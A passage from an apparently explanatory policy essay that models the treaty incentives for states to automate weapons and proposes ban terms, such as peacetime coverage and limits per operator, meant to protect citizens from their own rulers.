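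| This state's choice | Rival keeps people in control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control | 3 | 1 |
| Automate | 4 | 2 |

A state scores one point more by automating, whatever its rival does. If both states reason this way, both automate and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if neither had automated. A treaty could get both states to refrain only if each could detect the other's cheating.

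Suppose that each state values next year's score at 90 per cent of this year's, and that both would automate for good once either discovered the other cheating. A state then gains by cheating only if the chance of discovery is below about 11 per cent a year, so even poor inspections would be enough to deter it. But if secret automation might win a war outright, and so scored 10 instead of 4, a state would gain by cheating unless the chance of discovery was above about 78 per cent. The argument is therefore most convincing where automation brings a small advantage and a large risk of disaster, as with automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It is much less convincing for drones on a battlefield, where the advantage could be decisive and cheating would be hard to detect.

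Fujimoto and Benz suggest this cautiously, in one passage, and do not develop the idea. They also concede that governments are now reluctant to open their armed forces to inspection. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Even where the argument works, it protects a population only from foreign attack, not from its own ruler. One government has little to fear from another's riot police, and it might even want its rival's soldiers to be able to mutiny. In 1917 Germany helped Lenin travel home to Russia, hoping to weaken the country's war effort. But no ruler wants his own soldiers to have that freedom, so the easiest bargain for two hostile governments would leave forces used at home out of the treaty. Limiting the treaty to armed conflict would have that effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

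### Terms that would protect citizens

A ban meant to protect people from their own rulers would need terms that are missing from the talks or still in dispute.

| What the ban would need | The gap it would close | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| It applies in peacetime, to police and private guards as well as soldiers | Crackdowns that fall short of war | Human Rights Watch wants it to cover policing; the convention excludes riots |
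| It forbids autonomous weapons that target people, including weapons that only injure | Accurate or supposedly harmless weapons that meet existing law | The ICRC has proposed a ban on targeting people |
| It forbids making and owning them | Stockpiles that a ruler could use in a coup | The December draft covers only weapons that cannot be used lawfully |
| It limits how many weapons one person may control | A few loyal operators with a huge force | The December draft sets no such limit |
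| Each weapon physically needs an operator's signal to fire | Sudden changes of software | The December draft does not require it |

Governments would be least likely to accept the limit on weapons per operator, but it could apply only to forces used at home. Limiting police to one armed drone per officer would not weaken a country in a war, but the limit would work only if the army could not send its own drones to help the police.

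Surveillance would still need separate rules outside the treaty.

A parliament could do most of this before 2028. It could pass an ordinary law that forbids autonomous weapons in policing, makes it a crime to order or supply them, and gives citizens and police officers the right to go to court. Ten years ago, Human Rights Watch recommended national bans as well as a treaty. But a ruler with a majority can repeal an ordinary law.

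A treaty would add an obligation owed to other countries, but rulers can leave treaties too. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons generally lets a member withdraw a year after giving notice. A constitution could require a two-thirds vote of parliament before the government gave that notice. Without such a rule, a president who expected to lose an election in two years could give notice, wait a year and buy the weapons legally before the election.
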